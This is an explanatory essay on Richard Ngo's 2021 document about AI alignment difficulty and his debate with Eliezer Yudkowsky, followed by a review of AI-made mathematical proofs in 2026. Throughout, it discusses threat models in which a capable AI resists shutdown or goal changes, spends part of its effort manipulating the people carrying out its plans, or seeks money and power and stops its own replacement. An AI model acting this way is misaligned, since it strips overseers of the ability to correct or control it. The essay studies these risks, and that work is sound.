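# Richard Ngo's 2021 view on the difficulty of AI alignment, and how it changed

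## The 2021 debate and the document Ngo wrote for it

"Ngo's view on alignment difficulty" is a short document about how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems do what people intend. Ngo shared it as a Google Doc on 25 September 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it that December with margin comments from four other people: Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views Ngo was answering; Carl Shulman and Beth Barnes, researchers on AI risk; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on it.

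Richard Ngo was then a governance researcher at OpenAI, which built the language model GPT-3. He had already written a report on AI safety "from first principles". Filan (2022) discussed both the report and the debate with him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had come to think catastrophe was nearly certain. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult, but was unsure whether anyone would have to face the problem in that form.

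The document belongs to the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of chat logs that MIRI describes as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Ngo and Yudkowsky chatted on Discord in three sessions, on 5, 8 and 14 September, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Bensinger edited and posted the logs (*2021 MIRI Conversations*), mostly fixing typos, moving a few messages and removing some names. Other people join in later logs, including Paul Christiano, who argued with Yudkowsky about how gradual AI progress would be. The logs are harder to follow because both men were thinking aloud. Yudkowsky also admitted in an added preface that he had come with points to make while Ngo had come with questions, so some of Yudkowsky's replies look evasive.

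### The terms of the debate

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A system that could learn protein chemistry, then contract law, then how to run a company would be an AGI. AlphaFold 2 is not one, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose people train a planning system by rating its plans. They want plans that work, but if the raters can be fooled, the system may learn to produce plans that get good ratings without working. Yudkowsky sets the bar for success very low. In a later essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he says he would settle for a powerful AGI that does one world-changing engineering job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people.

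In this debate, *consequentialism* means choosing plans by searching for those that lead to a given outcome, and is unrelated to the ethical theory. Yudkowsky's example is a cat hunting a mouse. The room and the mouse's position vary, and the cat's movements vary with them, but the cat still catches the mouse. Something in the cat, or in the evolution and learning that shaped it, has selected movements that lead to that result.

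A *pivotal act* is one large action, done with an early AGI, that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky's usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He used this example to show how drastic a pivotal act would have to be, and did not propose doing it. He had another act in mind that was also politically unacceptable, but for which an AI would be easier to align.

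### Yudkowsky's argument for pessimism

The clearest short version of the argument comes from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the debate in a newsletter. Shah (2022) gives it in four steps, which can be arranged slightly differently as follows:

1. Developers will very probably keep improving AI until they reach AGI.
2. Some careless developer will then destroy the world, unless somebody first uses an AGI to carry out a high-impact plan that prevents it.
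3. The simplest way to produce such a plan is consequentialist reasoning: forecasting what will happen, looking for obstacles and searching for routes around them. A long list of shallow rules of thumb would go wrong too quickly.
4. A system that reasons this way is dangerous by default and hard to correct. Training selects for impressive results without settling which goals the system pursues, most goals are easier to reach for a system that survives and gains power, and no method yet proposed avoids the problem.

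The transcript of the first two sessions supports this and gives reasons that Shah had no room for. Ngo and Yudkowsky both took it for granted that AGI would come, and spent almost no time on the question. Yudkowsky argued that a pivotal act was necessary because time would be short. In the best case, he thought, there would be three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. An act that ended the danger would have to happen in that period. He thought it would also require AGI, because he knew of no such act that people could already carry out without it.

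Yudkowsky gave several arguments that the plan requires consequentialist reasoning. One was that the world is so complex that even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to achieve. A rulebook that matched a hunter-gatherer's success would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Another was that hard tasks break into many subproblems, and he expected training, as a search over possible systems, to find one coherent set of patterns that serves them all before it found a separate trick for each. Coherent here means not self-defeating. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges has thrown away an orange. To the extent that a plan avoids defeating itself in this way, it behaves as if a consistent preference governed it.

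Yudkowsky also thought such a system would be hard to confine to safe tasks, because doing research and taking over the world have more in common than people suppose. Similarly, nobody can train a good driver of red cars that can't drive blue ones, because the two skills overlap too much.

Soares used an analogy to explain why correcting an AI system is hard. He compared a plan that can push history towards a narrow target to a laser that must refocus itself in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. People who shut the system down are like the fog, and people who try to change its goal are like the mirrors, so they are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create. Yudkowsky approved of the analogy. He added that MIRI had once had a roomful of people spend several days inventing designs for a system that would let its operators switch it off, and that every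 design had failed.

The words "by default" in the fourth premise matter. Shah sent a draft to both debaters in November 2021. In the exchange that he and Yudkowsky later published, Yudkowsky asked for that phrase in place of a sentence saying that catastrophe follows unless people find a way to constrain an AI's goals. He made the same kind of correction to Ngo's summaries several times. He claimed that people are far from knowing how to build a safe system and will not have time to learn. He said that someone with a textbook from a century in the future could build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. He also objected to Shah calling this his "main argument", because he had been answering Ngo's questions and someone else's questions would have led him to give different answers.

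The claim about what training will produce has the weakest support in the transcript. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that he did not know how to convey it, and that people would need something like homework exercises to see the pattern. The examples of the cars and the oranges make the claim easier to understand, but they are not evidence that the methods developers use will produce this type of reasoner first, as the premise requires.

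### What Ngo disputed

Ngo accepted that AGI was coming and that a strongly consequentialist AI would be dangerous. He mainly objected to the idea that only such a system could save the world. He thought AI might become much better than people at understanding things while remaining much less *agentic*, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motives and the ability to pursue them over long periods. People could then use it to make a breakthrough in alignment research before anyone built the more dangerous type.

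Yudkowsky thought solving alignment was close to the worst possible choice of task, because an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He and Ngo agreed on a good deal about mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge stock of memorised patterns with deep search. If aliens had promised to save the world in return for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, he would have dropped everything to work on that. But he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. He argued that science is more dangerous because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and usually planning experiments, which is already a search for actions with particular effects.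 He thought that analysing data from a particle collider the AI had neither built nor run would be meaningfully less dangerous, but he saw no way to save the world with that either.

Ngo replied that these abilities come in degrees, depending on training. Human brains evolved for survival and for competition within a tribe, and hardly at all for science, so he thought it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at physics than one that matches Einstein at seizing power. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning but had little agency and became incoherent over long stretches. An AI scientist might similarly work well for a few days but fail over a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had memorised shallow patterns and that this would probably not scale to AGI. He also recalled a language model that was trained on stretches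 of about 380 tokens (word fragments) and then handled about 4,000, so an AI might overcome a limit that came from its training.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how ignorance affects people's judgments of whether two abilities can be separated. Yudkowsky said that people who do not know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo said that people who do not know how the abilities work will also tend to lump them together, and Yudkowsky agreed. This left open which error was larger, and neither had a way to measure it.

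For his other objection, Ngo imagined a system that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes a plan, without trying to achieve anything itself. It would reason about consequences but would not, in his sense, be a consequentialist. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he argued that the same system would become dangerous, without any internal change, if someone gave it the actual world as its hypothetical, because the danger is in the plan, whoever carries it out. Ngo then asked whether training could get such a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be enough to kill everyone if the system was designing nanomachines.

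This reply works only if the job is as hard as designing nanomachines. With a weaker system, people might notice that a plan would lead to an outcome they did not want. Shah made this point in his commentary, and it was partly why he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought a measure that fails against a superintelligence may still work long enough for people to use a weaker system well. Shah also wished the two had spent longer on whether a non-dangerous AI could improve alignment research, since so much else depended on it. They would have needed specifics for that, and Ngo had none. At the end of the first session he said he should think more about which pivotal acts he was willing to defend.

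When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Ngo questioned how far to trust the concept of consequentialism. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had put great weight on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. Deep learning then brought large gains without it. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was now making a similar mistake with consequentialism, relying on an idea that was sound in itself but a poor guide to the years before it applied. Yudkowsky replied that he had been right about what happens once an AI is capable enough, but had overlooked a less exciting way to reach that capability. He granted that another surprise was possible, but put the chance of being saved by one below 10%, largely because people were so badly prepared to take advantage of it.

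Ngo then asked what successful predictions the underlying theory had made. The theory was expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each outcome by how much it wants it and how likely it is. Yudkowsky gave everyday examples, such as people finding a new way to make money when a regulation blocks the old one. Ngo objected that everybody already knew this, and that people easily overrate a theory that fits facts they have seen. Yudkowsky answered that there were only two major cases of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people had to reason from them as well as they could. Ngo seems right that this is weak support for near-certainty, though this does not mean that alignment will be easy, and Ngo did not say that it would be.

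By the end, the two had traced much of their disagreement to timing. Ngo hoped for a long period in which AI was useful enough to enrich the world and help with alignment, but not yet able to take over. In that time, people could study such systems and governments could come to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky expected this period to be short, probably under five years, and thought any given government would probably fail to prepare.

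### From questions to a statement

On the first day, Yudkowsky had asked Ngo what he knew, as opposed to what he didn't know, that made him think alignment should be achievable. Ngo had mostly not answered. On 14 September he said he had been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models rather than make claims of his own, and at the end of that session the participants agreed that he would digest the discussion and write something. He posted the document eleven days later, explaining that he had "spent a lot of the debate poking Eliezer about his views" and now wanted to put forward more positive beliefs of his own.

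Ngo begins with the growth of general intelligence. AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems far less general than people had expected to need, and he thought this trend would continue through programming and many types of scientific research. He says he disagrees with Yudkowsky on two points here, but labels only the first, which is whether GPT-3's pattern-memorisation is on a continuum with general intelligence. He supports his side by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He then discusses three training methods he expected to contribute to AGI, and how much effort governments would have to make to reduce the danger. He closes with how the debate had changed his estimate of the risk.

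## Ngo's argument that general intelligence develops gradually

People once thought of chess as the height of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it was nearly useless for anything else. Go needed more flexible learning, yet the systems that beat the best players still could not do other things. Ngo saw the same pattern in protein folding and in the video games StarCraft and Dota, and expected it to continue until AI was superhuman at many types of research and white-collar work, including programming and proving theorems.

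Ngo assumed that Yudkowsky expected otherwise. Yudkowsky replied in the margin that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". The hypothesis is a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and proving it was a famous unsolved problem. Yudkowsky considered designing advanced nanomachines a different kind of task, as he had in the September debate.

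Ngo also thought an AI might pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to them, while still far from AGI. Yudkowsky accepted this only for restricted versions. He asked readers to imagine the reverse, a person trying to convince an AGI that they are one too. The person would need all of an AGI's abilities on top of their human ones.

Ngo suggested measuring a test's difficulty by the competence of the judge, the competence of the people the AI imitates, and the judge's effort, for instance in hours of preparation. He asked Yudkowsky for the highest values an AI could plausibly reach before the world ended, but Yudkowsky gave no figures. A five-minute chat in which an AI poses as an average person to an unprepared average judge is about halfway up the scale on competence and close to zero on effort. A physicist who spends a month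 preparing to question a supposed colleague sets a far harder test. An AI passing the easy test would not count against Yudkowsky's view, because he had already allowed for it.

### From memorising patterns to understanding them

Yudkowsky had called GPT-3 a shallow pattern-memoriser, but Ngo thought a continuous spectrum connects memorising patterns with general intelligence. He argued that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to represent them abstractly and to infer some parts of a pattern from others. For example, a model that predicts the text of thousands of recipes will do better if it has learned that ovens heat food than if it has learned only which words tend to follow "oven". When the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo thought the range of intelligence among non-human animals showed what this kind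 of growth looks like.

Yudkowsky wrote "Correct" beside the claim about abstraction, but he did not think it settled how far systems like GPT-3 could go. Designs older than the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, had learned shallow patterns and then struggled with deeper ones. He thought transformers might stall in the same way before they reached human depth. Ngo had no strong view on whether AI would need new designs. He doubted only that the algorithms of a system that memorises patterns must change sharply before it can reason reliably about something new, such as an open scientific problem.

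Ngo thought the success of deep learning fitted his position better than Yudkowsky's. He admitted that his advocacy "loses points for being post-hoc", since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. In a conversation with Ngo that MIRI published in February 2022, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. But it did not persuade him that developers could reach human level just by enlarging the same design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Yudkowsky also could not recall making any particular forecasts between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before AGI.

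### Why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees

Ngo expected Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sharp change to be human evolution. Chimpanzees use simple tools, while humans, with a fairly similar brain, have built computers and gone to the Moon. Yudkowsky's explanation was a *core of general intelligence*, a set of reasoning abilities that, once present, transfers easily to almost any task. Ngo offered a different explanation:

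1. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two species have not had long to diverge. A major new algorithm is therefore unlikely, and people should prefer an explanation that does without one.
2. Such an explanation exists. Humans have bigger brains, a range of small adaptations that help them learn from others, and a rich culture to grow up in.
3. Chimpanzees had no accumulating culture, so evolution did not select them for developing technology. Their intelligence is fairly general but is not aimed at learning economically valuable skills.
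4. Developers train AI on human culture, including huge amounts of language, from the beginning. Later systems will therefore not make a sudden gain by acquiring it.

The adaptations Ngo had in mind mostly affect motivation and attention, such as an infant's interest in language and mimicry. He thought they could have a large effect because culture accumulates only if people copy it accurately. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each generation passes on 90% of what it knows, about 12% survives after twenty generations, compared with about 82% if each passes on 99%. A modest improvement in copying could therefore let a species keep inventions it would otherwise lose, even if its way of thinking stayed the same.

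Shulman pointed out that other abilities may behave like this too. Suppose a task takes a hundred reasoning steps and one mistake ruins it. At one error per hundred steps, it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at one per thousand, about 90%. Shulman thought a lower error rate could have such outsized effects in programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion, and that AIs might develop forms of "super-culture" that don't work for humans. This is a serious problem for Ngo's conclusion, because even if culture explains the human jump and AI has already benefited from it, AI could jump for another reason.

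In the later conversation, Yudkowsky gave one such reason, which was that developers could plausibly just run more and more of an AI, whereas nobody can enlarge a human brain or join several together. Ngo had found this point less convincing after looking into it, because in 2021 it was hard to make a trained network better by giving it more computation while it ran. Yudkowsky replied that this weakness would lead people to invent better designs, plausibly before anyone reached general intelligence.

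Yudkowsky thought it naive to treat culture as a one-off event in the complicated history of humanity and to expect the history of AI to be simple. He said people imagine a smooth curve when they don't yet know the details. Ngo answered that humans will do whatever AI can't, which will smooth out its effects. He thought culture arrived so abruptly because early humans had no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it could bypass the human economy. But Ngo's answer concerns AI's impact on the world, and its abilities could still grow in jumps while people filled the gaps.

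Ngo compared his approach to the way Yudkowsky had challenged the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had extrapolated Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Yudkowsky had looked for the mechanism behind the trend and made a different prediction. Ngo thought he was now doing the same with Yudkowsky's extrapolation from human evolution. Yudkowsky replied that he did have a detailed picture of what systems like GPT-3 lacked, but that winning a debate by correctly listing the missing parts would not benefit the world.

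Yudkowsky later put this as a dilemma: stating a true theory of how to reach AGI does harm, and an argument based on a false theory is unsound. To get around this, he suggested that learning any details would predictably move people towards his view. Ngo said that learning the details of the human case had moved him away from it. Yudkowsky may have had a true theory, but nobody else could check it, and Ngo had little reason to defer to it.

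### Three imagined cases

Ngo described three hypothetical cases to show what his explanation implied. In one, chimpanzees have all the human adaptations for cultural learning and cooperation, and grow up in a culture as rich as a human one. He thought they could then do a range of paid jobs, mostly manual labour but plausibly also operating machinery. The nearest real evidence comes from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe. Ngo found the results moderately impressive but very uncertain, since only a handful of people had tried it and reports were probably biased towards success. He suggested comparing these chimpanzees with feral children instead of ordinary ones, but noted that abuse or earlier disabilities might explain much of the feral children's difficulty.

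Ngo also imagined a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. It might have evolved in an artificial environment where intellectual contributions determined which individuals reproduced. He claimed it would be superhuman at science and could make progress in new fields, much as a chimpanzee can find its way around an unfamiliar forest. He called this "a pretty weird thought experiment" and was unsure that it added much. Yudkowsky said he had trouble picturing such a species. He thought the idea assumed that training can make a system good at anything without giving it much general intelligence.

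The remaining case is closest to real AI. Ngo imagined a system trained only to answer questions, which it does as well as a human. He thought that getting it to match humans at a range of real-world tasks, without training it for them, would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than teaching a new abstract subject to adults. Barnes found this unintuitive. She thought predicting the world and influencing it probably have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for her point to rescue it, even if she was right. Barnes said she had not been defending Yudkowsky, "just disagreeing with you". Her objection stands, because Ngo had given no reason to think that predicting and influencing the world are as different as his analogy requires. Yudkowsky raised a different objection, asking what restricted set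 of questions could save the world without requiring a system that generalises dangerously.

### GPT-3, weak reasoners and nanotechnology

In the later conversation, Ngo tried to put his view in a form he and Yudkowsky could test. Yudkowsky had long argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is small compared with the whole range of possible minds. Ngo reasoned that if AI without much general intelligence could become better at research than the village idiot, it would be odd for it to stop just short of Einstein. Yudkowsky accepted that the gap was somewhat wider than he used to think, because the Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. But he suspected that such AI would get stuck below the village idiot, which Ngo called "a strong prediction".

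Ngo and Yudkowsky then replaced the village idiot with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Both agreed that this person had far more common sense than GPT-3, but Ngo was less sure that the person would do better on abstract scientific topics. He proposed giving such people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky thought the comparison unfair because GPT-3 had learned from enormous amounts of online argument, not one textbook. He suggested that a fairer test might give the person a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation to read and then imitate, with feedback. He added that many such people could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if paid well, which GPT-3 could not do.

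Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had breadth without depth, and that its skill at rearranging sentences about economics had about as much to do with science as a calculator's skill at arithmetic. Ngo asked about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new, because if it had read them online, it could do this without being able to do science at all. Ngo observed that this made it hard to find a test on which they would predict different results. Even a well-reviewed scientific paper by an AI would not count for much, since Yudkowsky had little faith in reviewers.

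Their discussion of nanotechnology had more effect. Ngo asked what kinds of thinking were needed to invent it. Yudkowsky's list included discarding generalisations that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a problem and working out which questions to ask. He said an AI would have to do this in areas where simulating a billion training examples was impractical. Yudkowsky then asked why a system capable of all this would fail to notice that humans exist, or that it exists itself.

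Ngo suggested that nanotechnology might be like a car, with thousands of parts that each do a specific job and few deep principles that its builders need. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines had not worked until people understood the mathematics of heat. But Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, about a century before Carnot's theory of heat engines. Ngo did accept that a system like AlphaFold would do only a small part of the work, because it can't produce new abstract concepts. He expected people to find clever ways around such limits, such as training one narrow system to generate data for another. Yudkowsky replied that if there is too little data to train a system, there is also too little to train another one to generate more.

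Ngo found much of this "fairly persuasive". He became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in what AI can do, though he suspected part of its appeal was a vague feeling that intelligence is magic. He also concluded that AGI was further away than he had thought, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

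Ngo made what he called an advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science, although he noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics.

AI has since made major advances in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a problem about the equations for fluid flow, proving that a smooth fluid at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a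 day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had accepted it.

These results confirm Ngo's forecast about theorem-proving, but they don't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had allowed for this possibility. They do show that AI can do more than repeat what it has read, since nobody had published these proofs before.

It is harder to judge whether the systems did the mathematics shallowly. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out being surprised by a scientist that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. The Navier–Stokes effort looks a little like this, because the agents sent one another 2.7 million messages, or about 500 a minute. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the method also relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba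 and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. The remaining task was to do this while keeping the force smooth.

The Riemann proof looks less shallow. After a very early look, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seems to use the full power of modern work in several advanced fields. According to Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof adapts an argument from a simpler setting, where the argument depends on a property that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right starting point, and Claude then "far outpaced" him, making tens of suggestions that astonished him. Yudkowsky's list of signs of depth included finding a new way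 to represent a problem. But mathematicians have not yet digested the proof, so it is too early to say how new its ideas are.

Ngo's forecast also covered the type of AI that would do this. He had started from systems like AlphaFold, which do one thing. But *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited a "general-purpose" reasoning model with an important geometry result that May, and Claude also writes software and holds ordinary conversations. OpenAI has not called its Navier–Stokes model general-purpose, but those agents could consult a stored copy of the internet and run code. So Ngo was right that AI would become this good at mathematics, but less right that systems very far from general would do it. The evidence better supports his continuum claim, since large language models like GPT-3 did develop into systems that can reason about open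 problems. However, developers have changed much besides the models' size, so this does not refute Yudkowsky's doubts about GPT-3's exact design.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about running more copies of an AI. OpenAI ran nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on a related problem, and when that worked, it moved many more onto Navier–Stokes. Ngo was right that people would fill the gaps, since OpenAI's staff steered the groups of agents and passed useful findings between them. Progress still did not feel gradual. Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a smaller new result. Mowshowitz shows that forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035 just before Alpöge announced one. Their surprise is weak evidence that the models themselves improved suddenly, because forecasters can also miss steady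 progress.

Yudkowsky was alarmed by the proof, calling it the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including AI research. His emphasis had changed since 2021, when he stressed how different such a proof was from designing nanomachines. The two statements are compatible if the danger lies in the methods rather than the theorem, but then the size of the danger depends on how well the methods work outside mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that they may work mainly in abstract areas like mathematics and code, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

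Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, comes close to Ngo's old hope that AI would become good at understanding the world before it became good at acting in it. He thinks superhuman research has arrived before broad real-world autonomy, so AI may be able to help with alignment in time. He calls this luck, because the companies are training their models for autonomy as well. That also means nobody has tested Ngo's third case, which required an AI trained only to answer questions. Snider's evidence partly counts against Ngo, who had imagined an AI scientist that works well for a few days but fails over a month, whereas Snider praises Claude because people can leave it working alone on a computer for weeks.

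## Ngo's case on training methods, government action and the size of the risk

How dangerous an AI becomes may depend on what its developers reward it for. Ngo expected three training methods to contribute to AGI, and he thought most of the danger came from one of them.

### The three training methods

*Self-supervised training* means training a model to predict parts of its data. GPT-3, for example, learned by predicting the next word of a text. Ngo expected developers to train models on code, books and videos as well.

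*Task-based RL* is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks with a clear end. For example, an agent summarises a report, and people score the summary.

*Open-ended RL* rewards an agent for reaching long-term goals in a rich environment. For example, an agent might run a simulated company for ten years and receive a reward based on the company's final value.

Most of Ngo's probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly by open-ended RL. He did not explain why in the document, but this fits what he had said in the debate about large-scale motives and the ability to pursue them over long periods. An agent that only writes summaries has little use for money or influence, but one that runs a company for ten years will probably get more reward if it learns to acquire both and to stop anyone from replacing it.

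Ngo thought disaster from open-ended RL was "a long way away", mainly because long-term feedback from the real world is so slow. If a goal takes a year to reach, an agent gets one result a year, while a program learning Go can finish thousands of games in a day. Running many copies produces more results, but the developers still have to wait a year for the first ones. They could use artificial environments instead, but Ngo expected that making these rich enough would be hard. He thought AI trained on bounded tasks would have changed the strategic situation by the time anyone managed it.

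Yudkowsky agreed that there were "years, plural" left at the current rate of progress. But he warned that people tend to call a big development distant right up until it happens.

Task-based RL is also limited by how well people can judge the work. *Iterated amplification* is meant to raise that limit. Suppose a person can't check a long computer program alone. They split the job into parts, give each part to an AI assistant and combine the answers into a verdict. Developers then train a new model to reach equally good verdicts by itself, and copies of that model become the assistants for harder jobs.

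Ngo thought this would reduce the risk by making task-based RL more powerful, presumably because developers would then have less need for the dangerous method, open-ended RL. But it would not directly help them align an agent trained that way, which he considered the hardest case. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would get iterated amplification to work before the world ended. He also gave little weight to human feedback, and thought that if task-based RL was safer, this was entirely because the tasks were bounded.

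### Whether environments are hard to build

Yudkowsky did not think a shortage of good environments would hold developers back, because posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two huge primes, but recovering them from the product is extremely difficult. He accepted that it takes some work to build simulations that are neither trivial nor impossible for current AIs, but he expected making the AIs smarter to be harder.

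This is convincing for mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the answer. It is less convincing for tasks like running a company. What the agent learns will carry over only if the simulated customers and competitors behave enough like real ones, and a problem can be very hard without being realistic in that way.

By 2026 researchers had built many of these environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys environments that give agents realistic tools and reward signals, both for testing and for training by reinforcement learning. In some of them a neural network generates the environment's responses. This favours Yudkowsky, since AI is helping to supply what Ngo expected to be scarce. But the survey also supports Ngo's view of training in the real world, because it describes the real world as impossible to reproduce and failures there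 as expensive.

It is less clear whether this training counts as open-ended RL. An agent rewarded for repairing a program has done a bounded task, even if the repair took hundreds of steps. Yet developers now have agents that can work alone for weeks. If those agents learned to do so from much shorter tasks, Ngo's forecast is less reassuring than it seemed, because long-term agency could develop without long-term rewards. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility in the debate with his example of a language model that handled much longer texts than it had trained on.

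### The scale of competent power

Ngo hoped that governments would use the time before open-ended RL became dangerous. To compare what different policies would demand of them, he proposed a measure he called the "amount of competent power applied". It combines how seriously decision-makers would have to take the danger with how powerful and competent they would have to be for the policy to make a real difference. He listed some past efforts, roughly from least to most, focusing on what the United States had done:

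| Past effort | Ngo's figures | What Ngo thought needed about this much |
|---|---|---|
| Banning chemical and biological weapons | | The US and China preventing any other country from becoming a leader in AI |
| COVID | | |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | | |
| International Space Station | About $75 billion | |
| Climate change | More than $154 billion | The US and China enforcing a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy |
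| Project Apollo | $156 billion in 2019 dollars; 400,000 people at its peak | A good-faith joint US–China AGI project |
| First World War | | |
| Second World War | | |

Ngo had only just thought of this framework and called his placements "wild speculations". His ranking does not follow spending. The US government spent trillions of dollars on COVID relief, but he ranked the response below a space station that cost $75 billion. He also noted that the climate money had not been spent very effectively. The scale is hard to use because it combines seriousness and competence, and a policy can need a lot of one and little of the other. For example, countries need little pressure to agree to a treaty they all want, but enforcing it may take very skilled inspectors.

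Yudkowsky called the first placement "wholly false" and thought the policy would take an effort closer to the First World War. He argued that people hated chemical weapons and nobody was making large profits from equipment that could produce them, whereas AI is profitable. Many of the countries that would have to give it up were American allies, and they would be especially unwilling to sign a treaty that let the US and China carry on. He compared such a treaty to banning advanced metal-forging so that nobody could overtake those two countries in making aircraft. He thought it would take credible threats of military action against former allies.

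He also found Ngo's ranking strange, because the US and China could set up a joint project by themselves, yet Ngo ranked it as harder than policies that other countries would have to accept against their will. According to an article that had struck Ngo, Kennedy and later Johnson offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission several times, and Khrushchev came close to accepting. Ngo was not sure the source was reliable, and nearly accepting an offer is much easier than carrying out a joint mission.

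Yudkowsky thought an effort like the Second World War would start to gain significant time, but he predicted that governments would fall far short of it.

### The chip supply chain

Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, which had little military value and which some countries used anyway. He added that the ban on biological weapons had failed completely, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest bioweapons programme in history. Ngo's lowest benchmark therefore shows how little effort it takes to sign such a ban, but is much weaker evidence of the effort needed to make one work.

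But Shulman thought the comparison with metal-forging was wrong in one respect. People can forge metal almost anywhere, while the most advanced chips came from a single supply chain that depended on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits onto chips. If AGI needed far more computing power than people were using in 2021, whoever controlled that chain could control who built AGI. This argument would fail if AGI needed very little computing power.

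This moved Yudkowsky "somewhat". He said a lock on AI chips might be possible with cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. That was roughly the level he had already given for Ngo's policy, so it is unclear how much his view had changed. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, perhaps with slightly older technology, and that stopping them would again mean threatening former allies.

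Shulman replied that China had already spent tens of billions of dollars trying, and had captured only part of the market for less advanced chips. One of ASML's best machines has over 100,000 parts, many of them unique. Yudkowsky asked how the world would cope if aliens seized ASML. Shulman guessed that rebuilding the company and its many suppliers would take more than two years but less than ten, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable. On this estimate, whoever controlled the supply chain could hold others back for years, but not indefinitely.

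Better software could shorten that time. In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. At that rate, a developer with a forty-fourth of the necessary computing power could catch up in seven years without new chips. Yudkowsky granted that the great powers might keep control for that long if AGI were as easy to recognise and contain as a nuclear weapon. But he worried that a change as large as the rise of deep learning would force them to police individual GPUs. Ngo did not expect another change like that, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously for decades.

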